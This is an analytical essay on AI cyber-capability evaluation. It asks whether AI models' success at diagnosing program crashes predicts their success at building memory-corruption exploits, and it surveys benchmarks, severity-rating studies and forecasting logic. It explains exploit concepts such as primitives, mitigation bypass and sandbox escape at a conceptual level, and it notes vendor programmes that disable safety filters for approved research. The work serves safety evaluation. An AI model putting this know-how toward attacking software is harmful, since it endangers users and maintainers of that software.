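# Whether AI Success at Crash Triage Predicts Success at Building Exploits

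## From a crash to a working exploit

Crash triage means finding out why a program crashed, judging whether an attacker could use the fault, and ranking the crash against others. Exploit construction starts from the same fault and uses it to take control of the program. AI systems now do both with some success. Triage is much easier to test, so it would help people who test AI systems for dangerous abilities if success at triage predicted success at exploit construction. Whether it does depends on how much the two tasks have in common.

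### Memory-safety bugs and crashes

A program keeps its data in memory, a long row of numbered bytes in which each piece of data has its own stretch. A memory-safety bug is a programming error that lets the program read or write outside the correct stretch, or keep using a stretch after giving it up (a "use-after-free"). *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, compares the error to requesting item 11 from a list of ten. Unless the programmer or the language blocks the request, the program may return data from some other list.

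About 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft catalogued between 2006 and 2018 were of this kind, according to the same guide. Such vulnerabilities are still common. SecurityWeek reported in June 2026 that one Chrome update fixed 28 serious flaws, 12 of them use-after-free bugs.

A program crashes when the operating system stops it for accessing memory that does not belong to it. Many memory-safety bugs cause no crash, or cause one only later. An access that misses its target by a few bytes usually stays within the program's own memory, so the operating system does not stop the program, which keeps running with damaged data.

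Developers therefore test with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program and halts it at the first bad memory access. The best known, AddressSanitizer, surrounds each piece of data with forbidden zones. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation explains that the tool exits at the first error because later reports from a corrupted program could be misleading. *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024), a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits, walks through a report for a program that sets aside four bytes and then reads a fifth. The report gives the size of the access, the line where it happened (line 5), the chain of function calls that led there, the line that set the memory aside (line 9), and a best guess at the type of error. The mistake itself is on line 4, where the loop condition allows one pass too many.

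That mistake is the root cause, the programming error that makes the crash possible. Here it is one line away from the reported failure, but it can be much further. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how Linux kernel bugs get from discovery to repair, examined 6,946 fixed bugs that Google's automated kernel tester, syzbot, had reported. In 10.3% of cases the fix was outside the directory where the kernel crashed, and in 4.2% it was in a different subsystem. These displaced bugs took a median of 55 days to fix, compared with 33 for the rest. Most fixes were in the same directory as the crash, but a directory is a coarse measure of closeness.

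One root cause can also produce many crashes. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for firmware testing tools, describes a case where a single bug caused most of about 1,600 crashes, and earlier analysts apparently missed a second bug because there were so many crashes.

### One bug, followed to the end

Suppose a photo viewer sets aside 64 bytes for a picture's caption. One part of the viewer checks that the caption in the file is no longer than 64 bytes. Another part copies the caption into that space and adds a four-byte language code, also taken from the file. The check doesn't count the code, so a 64-byte caption takes up 68 bytes, and the last four overwrite the picture's height, which is stored next to the caption. The letters of a language code, read as a number, come to more than a billion. Later, the drawing routine tries to draw that many rows and goes past the end of the viewer's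 memory, and the operating system shuts the viewer down.

The file with the 64-byte caption is a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers the bug, usually causing a crash, without giving the attacker control. At this stage the analyst needs only the file and a way to open it. Fuzzers, which are programs that feed other programs huge numbers of malformed inputs, produce such files by trial and error, so a PoC doesn't show that anyone understands the bug. Some bugs never get a reliable PoC. In Bai and colleagues' data, 44.7% of the bugs that depend on the timing of parallel operations had no reproducing input, compared with 22.4% of the others.

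To diagnose the crash, the analyst has to work back from the drawing routine to the length check. An ordinary crash log would point to the drawing routine, and a sanitizer would point to the copy. (If the developer had packed the caption and the height into one structure, the sanitizer would have missed the overflow, because it puts no forbidden zones between the members of a structure.) The analyst must find out that something overwrote the height, which write did it, and why the length check accepted the caption. The analyst then has to explain this so that a developer can act on it.

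The bug may have more than one good explanation, because the developer could lower the limit to 60 bytes, enlarge the slot to 68, or stop adding the code. *RCABench* (2023), a platform for testing root-cause tools, notes that a complex bug can have several root causes if the root cause is defined as the place that needs fixing.

An exploitability judgement is an assessment, made before any exploit exists, of whether the bug could give an attacker useful control. For the viewer, the analyst must know which bytes the attacker chooses (the four of the language code), what they overwrite, and how the viewer uses the overwritten data. If the neighbouring bytes had been unused padding, the judgement would be very different even though the root cause would be the same.

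Symptoms are a poor guide to whether a bug is exploitable. Bai and colleagues found that 26.5% of their kernel reports carried a harmless-looking symptom, such as a warning or a hang, and that for 10.8% of those the eventual fix changed code relevant to memory safety. Judgments that a bug is not exploitable are especially unreliable. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* argues that non-exploitability is the exception when there is enough time to prepare an exploit. It compares two versions of a small password server that do the same job, one storing its data in a flat array and the other in linked lists. An attacker who can flip a single bit of memory can exploit one version, while the other is provably immune. Exploitability can therefore depend on design choices unrelated to the original mistake.

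Building an exploit begins with a primitive, which is a repeatable, controlled effect obtained from the bug, such as reading or writing a chosen memory location. The viewer's crash already involves a stray read, but nobody controls where it goes. The analyst would have to produce an input that makes the viewer read or change a location the analyst has chosen, every time. Besides the diagnosis, the analyst would need to know how the viewer arranges its memory while it runs and what else lies near the slot at that moment.

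An exploit must also get past mitigations, which are defences that make a bug harder to exploit without removing it. One common mitigation moves the parts of a program to different addresses at every start, so an address from one run is wrong on the next. Another is the sandbox, which confines the part of a program that handles untrusted files, so an attacker who controls that part still has to break out. CISA notes that attackers have repeatedly found ways around both, but that a sandbox makes attacks harder by forcing attackers to find additional defects. The analyst must know which mitigations are active and produce whatever further primitives are needed to get past them, since a single four-byte overflow may not be enough.

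The usual goal is code execution, in which the viewer runs instructions that the attacker chose. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built the *ExploitGym* benchmark from 898 real vulnerabilities. They count an exploit as successful only if it runs code with privileges that the system's security model should not allow. They acknowledge that this leaves out other serious outcomes, such as the ability to read and write arbitrary memory.

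Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, divide the same route more finely. Their benchmark uses 41 bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and tests for 16 separate capabilities in five tiers:

- reaching the faulty code
- triggering the bug
- building primitives inside the engine's sandbox
- building primitives that reach the whole of the program's memory
- taking control of what the program executes

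The benchmark has no separate tier for diagnosis. It gives the AI agent the developers' patch at the start, and the patch largely reveals the root cause. ExploitGym withholds the patch by default but supplies a proof of concept (PoC) and a description of the bug. Both benchmarks therefore measure how well an agent builds an exploit after someone else has done part of the triage.

### A statement and a working object

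Triage produces claims about the program. *Automatic, Expressive, and Scalable Fuzzing with Stitching* (2026) describes an AI triage agent that reports a predicted root cause, a minimal crashing input, the bug type, the degree of attacker control, and a severity grade. Apart from the crashing input, these are all claims that are true or false whether or not anyone acts on them. If a report on the photo viewer were right about the length check but wrong about the name of the overwritten value, it would still be useful to the developer.

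An exploit has to work when someone runs it. A file for the photo viewer with one wrong byte would probably just crash the viewer again. A synopsis published at Dartmouth calls exploits "proofs by construction" that a system can perform a computation its owners trusted it not to perform. Graders can check such a proof by running it. ExploitBench tests each submission in three rounds, each with fresh random values, and counts a capability only if the submission demonstrates it in all three.

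Dullien's theory describes the difference more exactly. It treats a program as an imitation of the machine the developer had in mind. When a bug occurs, the real computer enters a state with no counterpart in that intended machine, which Dullien calls a weird state. Exploitation means steering the computer from that state until it violates a security property. In these terms, a root-cause analysis explains how the viewer got into a weird state, while an exploit is a program that controls what happens afterwards.

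Crash triage and exploit building call for different versions of the software. The most informative crash reports come from a program built with a sanitizer, which stops the program at the first memory violation and so prevents an attacker from taking it over in the usual way. Wang and colleagues therefore rebuilt all their ordinary application targets with sanitizers switched off.

Triage and exploit building are harder to separate when triage includes judging exploitability. Bai and colleagues count tools that search for primitives as triage if the tools are meant to decide which bugs matter, but they exclude building deployable exploits. One such tool, SyzScope, found high-risk primitives in a large fraction of the kernel bugs that syzbot had labelled low-risk. An analyst who judges exploitability this thoroughly has already done some of the work of building an exploit. A triage score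 that rewards these judgements might correlate with success at building exploits for that reason alone, even if finding root causes had no bearing on that success.

### Why triage is the easier ability to test

Triage is useful to defenders in itself. Automated testing now finds kernel bugs faster than maintainers can handle them. *Orion* (2025), a system that automates fuzzing, includes a triage agent because raw crash reports overwhelm developers with duplicates, false alarms and failures too poorly described to debug. A triage test requires a crash, the source code and a reference answer, though grading a written explanation can be difficult. A correct answer is of little use to an attacker if the bug is old and already fixed.

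Testing exploit construction takes more money and more caution. In ExploitBench, an attempt by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not publicly available in May 2026, cost $203.93 on average. Three attempts on each of 41 bugs would therefore cost roughly $25,000 for one model in one configuration. The cheapest model cost 77 cents an attempt and never got beyond triggering a bug, so testing costs the most for the models that evaluators have most reason to worry about. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $4,000 on hundreds of attempts to have Claude exploit vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox, and obtained two working exploits.

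Safety filters are a further obstacle to building exploits. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments under special programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic switch off these filters for approved security research. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88.2% of runs before the agent used any tools, and the remaining runs made no progress towards an exploit. An evaluator without such approval would have learned almost nothing about the model's ability to build exploits. Requests to explain a crash look more like ordinary debugging and are presumably blocked less often, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

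Wang and colleagues point out that a working exploit helps defenders assess severity, prioritize patches and check that a mitigation holds. But it also gives an attacker most of what they need, which a written diagnosis of the crash, such as a paragraph about a length check, does not.

These differences matter because of capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer's or government's policy requires added safeguards. The people responsible for a threshold on software attacks would like a warning before a model reaches it. A test that is cheap and safe to run could provide that warning if its scores rose before the model reached the threshold.

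If building an exploit requires understanding the bug, a model should be able to diagnose bugs before it can exploit them, which is the main reason to expect triage scores to rise first. The photo viewer suggests two ways triage scores could still fail to give a useful warning. First, the diagnosis leaves out most of what the exploit builder needs to know, such as the memory layout and active mitigations, so a model might explain the overflow perfectly for a long time without getting any closer to exploiting it. Second, an agent that could run the viewer without limit might find a usable primitive by experiment, without ever working out what was wrong with the length check.

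## What counts as success at crash triage

People use "triage" for at least four tasks: reproducing a crash, finding and explaining its root cause, judging whether an attacker could exploit it, and picking the most promising of many crashes. An agent can be good at one and poor at another, so a claim that a model "can triage crashes" means little unless we know which task it did.

### Reproducing a crash

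Reproduction means producing a PoC for a known bug. The best-known test, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), uses 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source code, found all of them, and the developers then fixed them. Most of the vulnerabilities are memory errors.

In the main version of the task, the agent receives the source code from before the fix, a runnable copy of the program, and a description of the bug, typically about 24 words long. It must return an input that triggers the bug. It can submit an input, see how the program responds, and try again. The grader then runs the input on the program before and after the fix. The agent passes if the input sets off a sanitizer before the fix but not after it. It also passes if the input sets off a sanitizer in the fixed program, even if the error is in a different place from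 the one described.

CyberGym doesn't grade agents on explaining the bug, and the description it gives them usually contains an explanation. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions from the developers' notes on each fix, and the researchers dropped bugs whose notes had too little detail on things such as location and root cause. A triage analyst starts with a crashing input and looks for its cause. CyberGym roughly reverses this task by giving the agent the cause and asking for a crashing input. For the photo viewer, the agent would be told that the length check ignores the language code, and would have to make a photo with a 64-byte caption.

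An example from the original tests shows how little a pass can require. The description named the faulty function and said that one block of an image file had to be shorter than five bytes. The agent found the function by keyword search, found a test image in the right format, and made a file that did not crash the program. It then added one byte, and the program crashed. The agent may have understood why the extra byte mattered, but it did not need to understand this to pass.

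Much of the difficulty comes from file formats. An agent running GPT-4.1 did best on tasks with reference inputs under 10 bytes and solved fewer than 8% of those with reference inputs over 100 bytes. When the input is long, the program usually reads a complicated format before it reaches the faulty code. An exploit builder also has to get through that format, but doing so is a separate skill from diagnosis.

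A pass is still some evidence of understanding. Agents typically submitted only about ten inputs per task, whereas a fuzzer would try enormous numbers, so they must have learned a good deal from the code. They also did much better in an easier version of the task that included the stack trace (the chain of function calls leading to the crash), which suggests that finding the faulty code was part of the difficulty. However, the reference inputs all came from a fuzzer, which needs no description of the bug.

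Some newer tests are even further from diagnosis. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) has 77 challenges with no target bug, and agents are scored by how many distinct crash signatures (fingerprints of crash reports) they produce. One bug can have several signatures. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues sorted crashes from ten known bugs by stack trace and got 20 groups.

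### Finding and explaining the root cause

Researchers test diagnosis by giving the agent a crash and asking it for the cause. Several teams have done this recently with quite different material.

*KernelDiag* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave a team of agents the crash report, log, and triggering system calls for each of 279 Linux kernel crashes. The agents could search the kernel's source code, and they returned a ranked list of suspect files and functions with a written explanation. *Holmes* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) worked with 73 crashes of the WeChat app on iPhones. Its system could not rerun a crash and had only the code and what the phone had recorded. *From Trace to Line* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) supplied sanitizer reports and debugger output for 50 bugs in open-source C and C++ programs. *Crash Report Enhancement with Large Language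 Models* (Al Fahim, Rafi and colleagues, 2025) used 492 crash reports from Java systems.

| Study | Memory-safety bugs | What counts as correct | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelDiag | A mixture with logic errors | The top-ranked function is the faulty one, judging by the developers' fix | 33.3% |
| Holmes | 53.4% "memory errors", including null pointers | The type of cause matches the label two senior developers chose | 65.7% |
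| From Trace to Line | At least 30 of the 50 | The exact lines match the developers' fix | 54.8% |
| Al Fahim and colleagues | None to speak of, since Java checks memory accesses | The top-ranked function is the faulty one | 43.1% |

These scores cannot be compared because each study counts something different as correct. Only *From Trace to Line* is mainly about the kind of bug that exploit builders use. Wang, Wang and colleagues say their kernel crashes include "diverse logic errors", and their worked example is a failed consistency check in a file system.

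The kernel result also depends heavily on whether the crash data names the faulty function. The name appeared in the data for 164 of the 279 crashes, and KernelDiag ranked the function first in 53.1% of them. In the other 115, it did so in only six (5.2%). Most of its success therefore came from picking the right name out of the crash data. That helps a developer, but it is much easier than tracing the photo viewer's crash back to a length check that appears in no log. The system did better on 50 newer crashes, at 48%. However, only 24% of those lacked the function's name, compared with 41% of the main set, so they may have been easier.

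KernelDiag's main results come from DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, so the 5.2% is a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 could do. The gap in results between crashes with and without hints is probably the more lasting finding, since any test of diagnosis that ignores it will fail to separate reasoning about a crash from reading the hints.

Written explanations are harder to grade than locations. In the KernelDiag study, GPT-5.2 rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for clarity and for agreement with the actual fix. Explanations based on the wrong function averaged 4.18 for clarity and those based on the right one averaged 4.28, a difference that was not statistically significant. For agreement with the fix, the wrong-function explanations averaged 2.48 and the right-function ones 3.65. Grading an explanation on how clear and plausible it sounds is therefore a poor way to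 tell whether it is true. Even for agreement with the fix, human raters scored the same correct diagnoses about a point higher than GPT-5.2 did.

Holmes found the faulty function in 87.6% of crashes but named the right type of cause in only 65.7%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguities such as whether a pointer is null or "garbage", meaning that it points to memory the program has freed or never set up. Confusing the two may be a small mistake for a developer, but it is a serious one for a security analyst, because a null pointer usually only lets an attacker crash the program, while a pointer to freed memory may let them take control.

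Measured success also depends on how finely answers are graded. In Xi and colleagues' basic set-up, GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini both found the right region of code in 44.3% of cases, but on exact lines GPT-5 scored 41.7% and GPT-4o-mini 22.6%. Forecasting exploit building from diagnosis requires a measure that separates strong models from weak ones, which the coarser score did not do here.

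All of this assumes that the grader knows the root cause. Most studies infer it from the developers' fix. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is unreliable because developers often treat the symptom. Even a good fix may be one of several, as with the photo viewer, and a grader who matches exact lines would accept only the one the developer chose. Li and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having developers label where the defect arose, whether or not anyone had patched it there.

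Some researchers instead test diagnosis by having the agent repair the bug, but a working patch is weak evidence that the agent found the cause. According to *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a benchmark of Linux kernel crashes, agents often stop a crash by making the function return early or by quietly replacing a bad value, without fixing the cause. Wang, Basque and colleagues compared their own repair agent with OpenAI's Codex on 178 vulnerabilities, and automatic checks did not distinguish between them. Experts who did not know which agent had written which patch then compared the patches for the 144 bugs that both had apparently fixed. They preferred the new agent's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and saw no difference in 37.

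Kim and colleagues have come closest to grading a PoC and a diagnosis separately. Their agents search Windows kernel components for unknown bugs without source code, and every report must contain a PoC and a root-cause analysis. An automated judge reruns the PoC, and a language model checks whether the analysis fits the recorded crash. When the researchers attached false analyses to 30 real crashes, the judge rejected all 30.

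Seven recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, submitted 334 reports, and the PoC worked at least once in 278 of them. Only one of those 278 reports gave a cause that the evidence contradicted, and one other had no analysis. This is far better than the KernelDiag result, presumably in part because the models are newer. But the agents chose which crashes to report and could leave out any they did not understand. GPT-6 Sol caused 431 crashes but submitted only 138 reports, though many of the crashes may have been repeats. An analyst who receives someone else's crash has no such choice, so the result does not show how well these models would diagnose a crash they had not produced.

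### Judging whether a bug is exploitable

Ideally, the agent would receive a crash and its cause and judge whether the crash is exploitable, and the grader would compare that judgement with what attackers can actually do. Researchers mostly test severity ratings instead, which are easier to obtain.

Feng, Li and Zhang published such a test in *Narratives Mislead* (October 2026). They took 240 reports from Huntr, a site where companies pay outsiders for finding flaws, and gave eight language models the full text, including the finder's steps for reproducing the flaw and claims about its impact. Each model had to assign a score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and divides into levels from None to Critical. The answer key was the rating the vendor and the finder had agreed on.

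The best combination of model and prompt gave the right level for 49.58% of reports, compared with 39.17% for always answering "Medium". Most errors were overratings, and every combination overrated at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 Low reports. Feng and colleagues suggest that a high rating needs only one plausible route to harm, while a low rating needs evidence that no worse route exists, which reports rarely contain. This is consistent with Dullien's argument that a bug can seldom be proved safe.

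Severity is only a rough stand-in for exploitability, for several reasons:

- CVSS combines how easily an attacker can reach and use a flaw with how much damage would follow. A flaw that is trivial to exploit can get a modest score because little is at stake.
- The labels are the product of negotiation. Four of the reports also had a rating in the US government's vulnerability database, and the two ratings differed for three of them, in one case by 8.1 to 3.5.
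- The flaws are mostly of the kinds found in web software. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page, accounts for 69 of the 240. A model that misjudges these may do better or worse on a memory overflow.
- The model reads a person's account of the flaw, and that person often earns more if the rating is higher. A crash report contains no such sales pitch.

The models tested are also old, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 among the strongest. Feng and colleagues doubt that capability alone would solve the problem because the stronger models were not clearly more accurate, but they have not yet tested frontier models systematically.

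*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update on its search for flaws in important software, covers 1,752 findings in open-source code that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, found that 90.6% were real flaws but that only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. The model was thus much more accurate about whether a flaw existed than about how severe it was. Because the review covered only findings the model had rated high or critical, the figures do not show how often it underrated a serious flaw.

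Kim and colleagues report a much better result on a narrower task. They gave their judge, GPT-6 Sol, the written root-cause analysis and stack trace for each of 30 publicly reported Windows kernel vulnerabilities, and asked whether the bug's impact was running code remotely, gaining privileges, leaking information, or only crashing the system. GPT-6 Sol matched the vendor's label in 95.2% of queries, and all its mistakes understated the impact by labelling a bug that lets an attacker gain privileges as an information leak. Choosing an impact class is closer to judging exploitability than assigning a CVSS score is, because the class depends mainly on what the bug lets an attacker do to memory. The result also suggests that the judgement is fairly easy given a good diagnosis. However, the sample is small, and the model's training data may have included some of these public reports.

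None of these studies checked a verdict by testing whether anyone could build the exploit. Researchers could do this with the bug sets of ExploitGym and ExploitBench by first asking a model for its verdict on each bug, then comparing the verdicts with the exploits that agents later produced. If no agent exploited a bug, whether it is exploitable would remain unknown.

### Choosing among many crashes

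On 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) public tally of flaws its models had found in open-source code listed 37,966 candidates, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376. Someone has to decide which to look at first. In this task, the agent would receive a set of crashes and rank them by how promising they are. An attacker and a defender might want different rankings, since the attacker needs only one good bug and the defender has to worry about all of them.

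Published tests mostly cover two preliminary steps, one of which is grouping crashes that share a bug. *GPTrace* (Herter and Açilan, 2025) used a language model to compare crash data and sort more than 300,000 crashing inputs, which belonged to 50 known groups. A perfect score would mean that the tool had separated the bugs correctly, but it would not help anyone decide which of the 50 to work on.

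The other step is discarding false alarms. *FuzzAgent* (2026), a system that tests software libraries, reduced 1,098 raw crash reports to 128 candidate bugs, of which human reviewers accepted 102. In eight of the 26 rejected cases, the system had misidentified the root cause, so filtering depends partly on diagnosis. In 12 others, it had missed a documented rule for calling the library. Those crashes were real, but the test had caused them by misusing the library.

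A bug confirmed as valid may still be useless to an attacker. In Anthropic's tally, the reviewing firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked as valid, but these include flaws that maintainers will probably never fix, for example because the program rarely runs the faulty code. Anthropic's Firefox test does require the model to choose among crashes, but only as one step in building an exploit.

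### Which score could serve as the predictor

Diagnosis is the best candidate of the four. It is the ability an exploit builder most plausibly needs first, and a grader can score it without asking the agent to produce any part of an exploit. A useful test would need memory-safety bugs, crash reports that do not name the faulty function, and a grader who checks the stated cause against evidence from the crash. *From Trace to Line* comes closest to this test in its choice of bugs, and Kim and colleagues come closest in their grading. Xi and colleagues drew their 50 bugs from ARVO, a collection of reproducible OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities that also supplied 1,368 of CyberGym's tasks. Researchers could therefore score diagnosis and reproduction on the same bugs with little extra work.

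A good test of exploitability judgement might predict exploit building more accurately, but partly because judging exploitability carefully already involves some of the work of building an exploit. For memory-safety bugs, no such test uses real exploits as the answer key. Ranking is even less useful as a predictor at present, because the published scores measure grouping and filtering.

A computer can grade reproduction, and developers have published many scores for it, but reproduction is also part of building an exploit. ExploitBench counts triggering the bug as the second of its five tiers on the way to an exploit. If CyberGym scores tracked exploit scores, that would link an early stage of exploit construction to a later one, without showing whether diagnosis played any part. CyberGym also no longer separates the best models well. Kim and colleagues note that Anthropic has dropped it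 from its system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, because of saturation.

Even so, most of the evidence people quote about AI and crash triage is of this kind. Kim and colleagues compare ten earlier security benchmarks for AI agents. Two test reproduction, three exploitation, four bug discovery, and one reverse-engineering. None mainly tests the diagnosis of a given crash. Studies of diagnosis come mostly from software engineering, where the aim is to help developers fix crashes, so there was no reason to test whether the same model could exploit the bug.

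## What it means for triage to predict exploit building

The claim that triage predicts exploit building can mean at least four things. If diagnosis is the measure of triage, they are:

- Necessity: a model cannot exploit a bug unless it has diagnosed it.
- Within one model: the model exploits a larger share of the bugs it diagnosed than of the bugs it did not.
- Across models: the models that diagnose more bugs also exploit more bugs.
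- Over time: models become good at diagnosis first, and good at exploit building a fairly regular interval later.

Only the over-time claim gives early warning, because the other three don't imply anything about how long it will be before some future model can build exploits. The necessity claim lets an evaluator conclude that a model that fails at diagnosis can't build exploits. The within-model claim helps a defender guess which bugs a particular model will exploit, and the across-model claim lets an evaluator rank today's models with a test that is easy to run.

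Proposals for early warning have often looked for smaller abilities that a model must have before it can have a dangerous one. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) calls these "precursory capabilities" and recommends watching for them. It contrasts them with the thresholds in company policies, which may be levels of ability with no causal link between them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes precursory capabilities as "but for" skills, because the dangerous action is impossible without them. But a model could acquire a necessary skill at the same time as everything else it needs, in which case the skill would give no warning.

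### One model and 100 bugs

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 100 bugs. It diagnoses 80 and exploits 8, and all 8 are among the 80. (These numbers, like those of the other models described as invented below, are only for illustration.)

| | Exploited | Not exploited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Not diagnosed | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

In this table, a failed diagnosis rules out an exploit, while a successful one gives a 10% chance. The chance across all bugs is 8%, so learning that the model has diagnosed a bug hardly changes the forecast. Only failed diagnoses are useful for prediction, and they become rarer as models improve. If a model diagnosed 98 of the 100 bugs, exploits could be ruled out for only two.

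The table is also weaker evidence for necessity than it looks. If diagnosis made no difference and the 8 exploits were spread randomly across the 100 bugs, all 8 would be for diagnosed bugs about 16% of the time. An evaluator would need more exploits, or more undiagnosed bugs, to be confident that diagnosis was necessary.

Even a clear within-model difference would not show that the diagnosis helped. Some bugs are easier both to diagnose and to exploit, for instance because the faulty code is short and easy to reach. A model would tend to succeed at both tasks on those bugs even if it made no use of the diagnosis.

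### How the four claims come apart

Each claim can be true when the others are false. Four more invented models, each tested on 100 bugs, show this for the within-model and across-model claims:

| Model | Bugs diagnosed | Exploits among diagnosed bugs | Exploits among the other bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| B | 80 | 16 (20%) | 4 (20%) |
| C | 50 | 18 (36%) | 2 (4%) |
| D | 80 | 8 (10%) | 1 (5%) |

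If A and B were the only models, the across-model claim would be true, since B is better than A at both tasks. The within-model claim would be false, because neither model is more successful at exploiting the bugs it diagnosed than the ones it didn't, and both exploit some bugs they did not diagnose. If C and D were the only models, the within-model claim would be true of both, but the across-model claim would be false, because the model that is better at diagnosis builds fewer than half as many exploits as the other. If each model gained both abilities in a single release, the over-time claim would be false as well.

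The claim that diagnosing a bug is necessary for exploiting it is harder to separate from the claim that diagnosis predicts exploitation. If diagnosis is necessary, a model that exploits some bugs and leaves others undiagnosed must have a higher exploit rate on the bugs it diagnosed. Necessity can hold without prediction only in extreme cases, such as when every current model diagnoses all 100 bugs but the number exploited ranges from 0 to 50 across models. Diagnosis might still be necessary, but triage scores would not distinguish between these models. If both abilities had arrived in the same release, the scores would not have given advance warning of exploit building either.

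The over-time claim could be true even if the other three were false. Suppose three generations of models each reach 80% on diagnosis in January and 20% on exploit building in July. Suppose also that the agents find their exploits by trial and error, as often on undiagnosed bugs as on diagnosed ones, and that the small differences between rival models are random. People could then use the January score to predict exploit building six months ahead, but they wouldn't know why the pattern held, so they would have little reason to trust it for the fourth generation.

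### Exploit success as a product of rates

If every exploit has to pass through diagnosis and then through a primitive, the chance of exploiting a bug is a product of three rates:

share of bugs diagnosed × share of those that yield a usable primitive × share of those that become a working exploit

The last two are conditional success rates, meaning the share of attempts that reach a later stage out of those that reached the earlier one. Suppose a model diagnoses 80% of bugs, gets a primitive from 5% of those, and turns half of the primitives into exploits. It exploits 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2% of the bugs. If its successor's rates are 95%, 60% and 50%, the successor exploits 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 28.5%.

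Exploit success has risen about 14-fold, with better diagnosis contributing a factor of 1.2 and better primitive building a factor of 12. If only diagnosis had improved, exploit success would have reached just 2.4%, or 2.5% with perfect diagnosis. An evaluator who tested only triage would have seen the score rise from 80% to 95% but could not have detected the improvement in primitive building.

The middle rate is probably the one to worry about. In Lee and Brumley's tests, publicly available models routinely triggered crashes but did not reliably build the primitives needed to escape the browser engine's sandbox. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study using the same benchmark, therefore reports separately how many runs get past that point. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends "bottleneck assessments", which test a model on the tasks that currently hold attackers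 back. For the invented model, that task would be building primitives.

The middle rate can also change without a new model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows. Another team then gave the same model better tools and prompts, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Retries alone can have a large effect. If tries were independent, a model with a 5% chance of building a primitive on each try would succeed at least once in 20 tries about 64% of the time. They usually aren't independent, because a bug that is hard on the first try tends to stay hard.

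How much retries help depends on what the agent loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an evaluator who tests an agent ten times at each of four steps and sees only failures. The evaluator wants to be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing all four steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the test results support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only 10. Exploit builders usually keep much of their progress, since they can restart a crashed program and reuse what they have learned about it. In ExploitBench, too, an agent that has demonstrated a capability keeps the credit for the rest of the run.

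Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can overestimate or underestimate how often an agent completes all of them. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time, and both succeed exactly when some hidden factor is present, such as the agent knowing the program well. The agent then completes both steps half the time, but multiplying the rates gives a quarter. Multiplication is safe only if the evaluator measures the later step's rate on the cases that passed the earlier step. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) found that a method for estimating success on a whole task from success on its parts underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks.

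Mathematics provides an example of the opposite error. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 354 problems and, separately, on the intermediate steps of each. Depending on the model, in 33–48% of the problems it solved every tested step but failed the whole problem, even when given a list of the steps and their answers. Removing apparent grading errors lowered the range to 24–37%. These figures are not typical of mathematics, because the researchers had selected problems on which a small model showed this kind of gap. The models were also well behind the best of late 2026. Still, an agent could plausibly do well on separate tests of diagnosis and building primitives but fail to combine the two.

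### Saturation

A triage score can also stop being informative when the best models all score near the maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines a test as saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models. Suppose four models score 95%, 96%, 97% and 98% on diagnosis and 5%, 30%, 2% and 12% on exploit building. The differences in diagnosis are too small to mean much, so they cannot explain the differences in exploit building, even if every exploit required diagnosis.

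As a simple check, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) divides the gap between the top model's score and the median model's score by the range of possible scores. A small ratio means the test has little room to distinguish good models from average ones.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* notes that saturation isn't always bad, because if the test was valid, models can now do the task. But when an early-warning test is saturated, models passed the warning level at some point in the past. The score no longer changes, so it doesn't show how much of the lead time (the interval between the warning and the dangerous ability) is left.

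### General ability as a common cause

Triage and exploit scores could rise together just because newer models are better at nearly everything. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies in which correlations between tests averaged 0.56 and 0.73.

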